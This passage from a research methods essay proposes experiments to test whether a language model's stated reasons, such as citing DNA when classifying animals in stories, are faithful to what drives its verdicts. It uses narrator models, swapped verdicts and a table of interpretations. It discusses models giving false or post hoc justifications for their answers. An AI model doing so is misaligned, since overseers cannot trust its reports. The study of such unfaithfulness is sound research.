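One check is to tell the model about DNA it would already have inferred. For example, researchers could take a story about an animal with raccoon parents and add a sentence saying that a laboratory found raccoon DNA. If the model was already relying on the animal's DNA, its verdicts should hardly change. If the probability of "raccoon" rose from 0.70 to 0.90 (again, invented figures), the added sentence would probably be giving DNA extra weight, but researchers would first have to rule out that the model had been unsure about the DNA.

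Researchers could also break the link between the parents and the DNA without stating which species' DNA the animal has. The story could say that scientists replaced the genetic material in the fertilised egg with material from an unidentified species. If swapping the parents still changed the verdict by 0.60, parentage wasn't affecting it through DNA. If the effect disappeared, DNA would be a more likely mediator, though the added sentence also draws attention to genetics. Activation replacement avoids this problem because it leaves the story unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals.

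Gui and Toubia's solution was to tell the model that the price had been drawn at random. This reduced errors for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Their new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer instead of playing the customer, so the information about randomness may explain only part of the reduction. In the animal study, a similar note could make the model less likely to guess an animal's DNA from its coat. It shouldn't stop the model from inferring DNA from the parents, because animals inherit their parents' DNA even when researchers choose the parents at random.

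### Controls on the stories

The researchers can replace the raccoon and skunk with invented species to check whether the model is repeating the adult answer from retellings of Keil's study. If the effects and citation rates stay about the same, memory of the original study probably doesn't explain them. But the training data contain nothing about an invented animal, so the story has to state more facts, which may give those facts too much weight. Real but unfamiliar animals, such as Asplin's hoatzin, are a reasonable compromise.

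The researchers should also reword the stories, since GPT-3's agreement with people about household objects fell sharply when Musker and Pavlick changed the presentation. The standard error of 0.035 covers only random variation in answers to the same wording. If the effect of DNA varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging over five wordings would leave a standard error of about 0.045, no matter how many answers the researchers collected for each. Ten answers to each of ten wordings would therefore be more useful than 100 answers to one.

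For a neutral edit, the laboratory might also report the animal's blood group, which in this story has nothing to do with its species. If changing group A to group B changed the chance of "raccoon" by 0.04, an effect of 0.05 for DNA would be very little evidence that the model uses DNA to decide.

The wording of the question about reasons may also matter. When Rose and Nichols asked people to explain the features of biological kinds, people overwhelmingly cited purposes. They cited DNA for differences within a species, but cited purposes again for differences between species. A model might also cite DNA more or less often depending on the question, even if it always classified animals the same way. Researchers could add the animal's purpose as a fourth factor, which would double the number of versions to sixteen.

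The researchers should collect some answers with the verdict first, some with the reason first, and some with only a verdict. The verdict-only answers show whether asking for a reason changes the verdict. Suppose the effect of DNA is 0.05 when the verdict comes first but 0.40 when the reason comes first. This would suggest that writing about DNA makes the model use it. The model's appeals to DNA could be fairly faithful when it gives the reason first, but false when it gives the verdict first.

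### A narrator that knows only the verdict

The researchers could also give a second model the story and the first model's verdict, then ask it to write a reason. The second model has no access to how the first model reached its verdict. If it cites DNA in the same places and as often as the first model does, the first model's explanations provide no evidence that it has any special access to how it makes its judgments.

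This comparison follows the standard Wang (2026) proposes in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*. Wang asks researchers to specify what an explanation should identify, show that a narrator who only gives a convincing account would fail the same test, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit their conclusions to what they tested. In one of Wang's examples, a model explains people's gambling choices by their dislike of losses. Changing which outcomes count as losses would test that explanation, but a convincing account of the original choice would not.

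Wang wrote the standard for models' explanations of human decisions, which can accurately describe how a model predicted someone's choice and still be wrong about why the person made it. That problem doesn't arise when a model explains its own verdict. Researchers can also give a model the same story hundreds of times without its earlier answers carrying over, which they can't do with a person.

The narrator has to be a different model, because a second copy of the same model given the same text would not be independent. A transformer that receives a story followed by the word "raccoon" computes the same internal states whether it generated the word or a researcher inserted it.

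Researchers can use this fact to try another of Wang's suggestions, swapping the verdict. They could insert "raccoon" where the model would nearly always have written "skunk" and ask it to continue with a reason. Wang points out that people can give convincing reasons even for choices that an experimenter has secretly switched. If the model readily cited DNA to support "raccoon", it could evidently give such reasons for verdicts it would hardly ever reach. This wouldn't prove that its reasons for its usual verdicts were false.

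A matching narrator also doesn't prove that the explanations are false. If DNA determined the verdicts, a narrator that guessed DNA from general knowledge would also be right. The comparison is more informative when the model classifies in an unusual way. The looks-based model should cite appearance more often than an outsider would expect if its explanations are accurate, but it cites appearance in only 12% of answers.

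Wang also raises the possibility of using models whose methods the researchers already know, which would make the test stricter. Researchers could train one copy of a model to classify by parentage and another to classify by coat, much as Plunkett and colleagues trained models to follow random preferences. When both copies give the same verdict on a story, the narrator receives identical information and can't tell them apart. If each copy still cited the feature it was trained to use, the explanations would contain information about how the copies reached their verdicts.

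The table lists the main patterns researchers might find and the conclusions they could draw. Each conclusion applies only to the model and the kinds of stories they tested.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Changing the stated DNA affects verdicts far more than neutral edits do, and the model usually cites DNA | Stated DNA influences the verdicts, and the model is generally right to cite it |
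| Stated DNA has a large effect, but the model rarely cites it | The explanations omit an important factor |
| The model often cites stated DNA, but its effect is too uncertain to tell from zero | The researchers need more answers before calling the citations false |
| The model often cites stated DNA, and precise estimates put its effect close to zero in every version | The citations are false |
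| The model cites DNA mainly when it agrees with the verdict, although DNA has little effect | The reasons are probably post hoc justifications |
| Parentage loses its effect once the story states the DNA, and confirming the DNA that the model expects leaves the verdicts unchanged | Inferred DNA may be a mediator, so citing it may be faithful |
| Parentage loses its effect once the story states the DNA, but confirming the expected DNA changes the verdicts | Stating the DNA may have created some of the reliance on it |
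| The effect of DNA disappears with invented species or new wording | The original result depended on familiar animals or on particular wording |
| A narrator cites DNA in the same places and at the same rate | The explanations don't show self-knowledge, though they may still be correct |
| Copies trained to use different factors give different, correct reasons for the same verdicts | The explanations contain information about how the model reached its verdicts |
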